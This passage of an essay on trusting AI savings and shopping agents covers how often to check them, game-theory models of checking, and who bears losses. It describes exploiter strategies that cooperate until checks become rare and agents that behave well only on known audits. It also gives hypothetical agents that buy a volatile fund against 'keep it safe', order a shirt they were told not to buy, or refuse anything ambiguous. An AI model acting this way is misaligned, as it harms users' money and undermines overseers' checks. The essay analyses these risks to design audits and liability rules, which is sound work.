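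The experimenters also gave the 5 points away, but real insurance costs money. If the premium were 1% of the deposit, she would pay $10 a year, a fifth of the total gain.

### How often to check

Even with insurance or escrow, a customer can't know whether the agent is dividing the gain as promised unless somebody checks, which takes time. Some recent models define trust as the decision to check less often, rather than as the amount an investor sends.

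In *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated populations whose members copy whichever strategies earn the most. One strategy checks its partner every round until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected. It then checks only 25% of the time, but permanently returns to checking every round if it catches the partner defecting. Another strategy exploits this by cooperating until the checks become rare and then always defecting.

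In the prisoner's dilemma, occasional checking was the most common strategy at moderate checking costs, even with these exploiters present, and it made the population more cooperative. Part of the benefit came from overlooking mistakes, since a player who checks every round and always retaliates can turn one error into a long series of retaliations. But when Perret and colleagues reduced checking from 25% of rounds to 4%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, though it rose in games with less to gain from defecting. By their formula, an exploiter gets away with about four rounds of defection at 25%, and about 21 in a 50-round game at 4%.

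The same reasoning applies to the savings account. Suppose the company has promised the woman half the gain but could keep all $50, and that she checks in a fraction *p* of years and leaves if she finds it cheating. The company earns 25/(1 − *d*) in total if it is honest and 50/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)) if it cheats. It does at least as well by being honest when *p* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. Checking one year in four is enough if *d* is at least 0.8, while checking one year in 25 requires a *d* of about 0.96.

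In her final year, she can no longer deter the company by threatening to leave, so only a penalty can. If an auditor examines a quarter of closed accounts, the penalty must be at least $100 to outweigh the $25 the company could gain. The auditor has to choose the accounts at random, because an agent that knew which ones would be examined could behave well only on those.

She has little reason to check the statements herself. Once the fixed rule protects her deposit, she has at most $25 a year at stake, which may not be worth an hour of her time. An auditor who examines a sample from 10,000 accounts spreads the cost of the audit across all of them.

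In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model what can happen if checking stays expensive. Developers choose between safe and unsafe AI, and users decide whether to adopt it and how often to check it. A safe product is worth 4 to a user and costs the developer an extra 0.5 to make. A situation where developers make safe AI and everyone uses it without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds that extra cost.

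In one set of simulations, the penalty was only 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers still made safe products because enough users checked. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users eventually stopped using the technology. Simulated users and developers that learned by trial and error stayed cooperative at somewhat higher costs, especially if they experimented more.

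These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and the model assumes all users are alike. It is still reasonable to conclude that customers should keep checking even after a few good years, and that a company that wants their confidence should make checking easy.

### Who pays when the agent goes beyond its instructions

Limits and audits can't prevent every loss. Suppose the woman asks the agent to keep her money safe, and it buys a volatile fund that loses $200. The purchase is within the agent's spending limit, and the custodian carries it out correctly. Wagman illustrates the same problem with a holiday booking. An agent with a $5,000 budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

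Wagman says no rule currently determines who bears such a loss. It could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, or the payment provider. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that the agent itself can't pay, because US law doesn't hold software responsible. Card protections help in some cases, but according to PYMNTS's report on the panel, credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

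Payment protocols don't settle who is accountable either. An early version of AP2 proposed nearly always holding the user, the merchant or the card issuer accountable, and the agent only if one of its important decisions was wrong. It didn't list the company that built the agent, although that company would presumably have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Version 0.2 sets out what evidence the parties can use, but leaves it to others to resolve disputes.

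Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented them most cheaply. For the volatile fund, that is the company, which could have turned "keep it safe" into a list of permitted investments and shown it to the woman before she deposited. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel similarly thought that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. But providers would then charge for the risk or build agents that refuse anything ambiguous. If the woman had approved a list that included the fund, it would be fairer for her to bear the loss.

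Somebody has to prove what the user asked for. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted a general permission that the user gave weeks earlier.

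The article proposes that the provider turn each request into specific limits, have the user approve them, and attach them to every later step. Each system would check the limits before acting, and any later change to the records would be detectable. The AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill on agents' duties to their users, would require many agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking one company's records to another's.

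Companies may need a financial reason to build that chain. Wagman cites a precedent from the card industry, which made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Under a similar rule for savings agents, the company would bear any disputed loss unless it could produce the customer's instruction, the limits she approved and the trades that followed.
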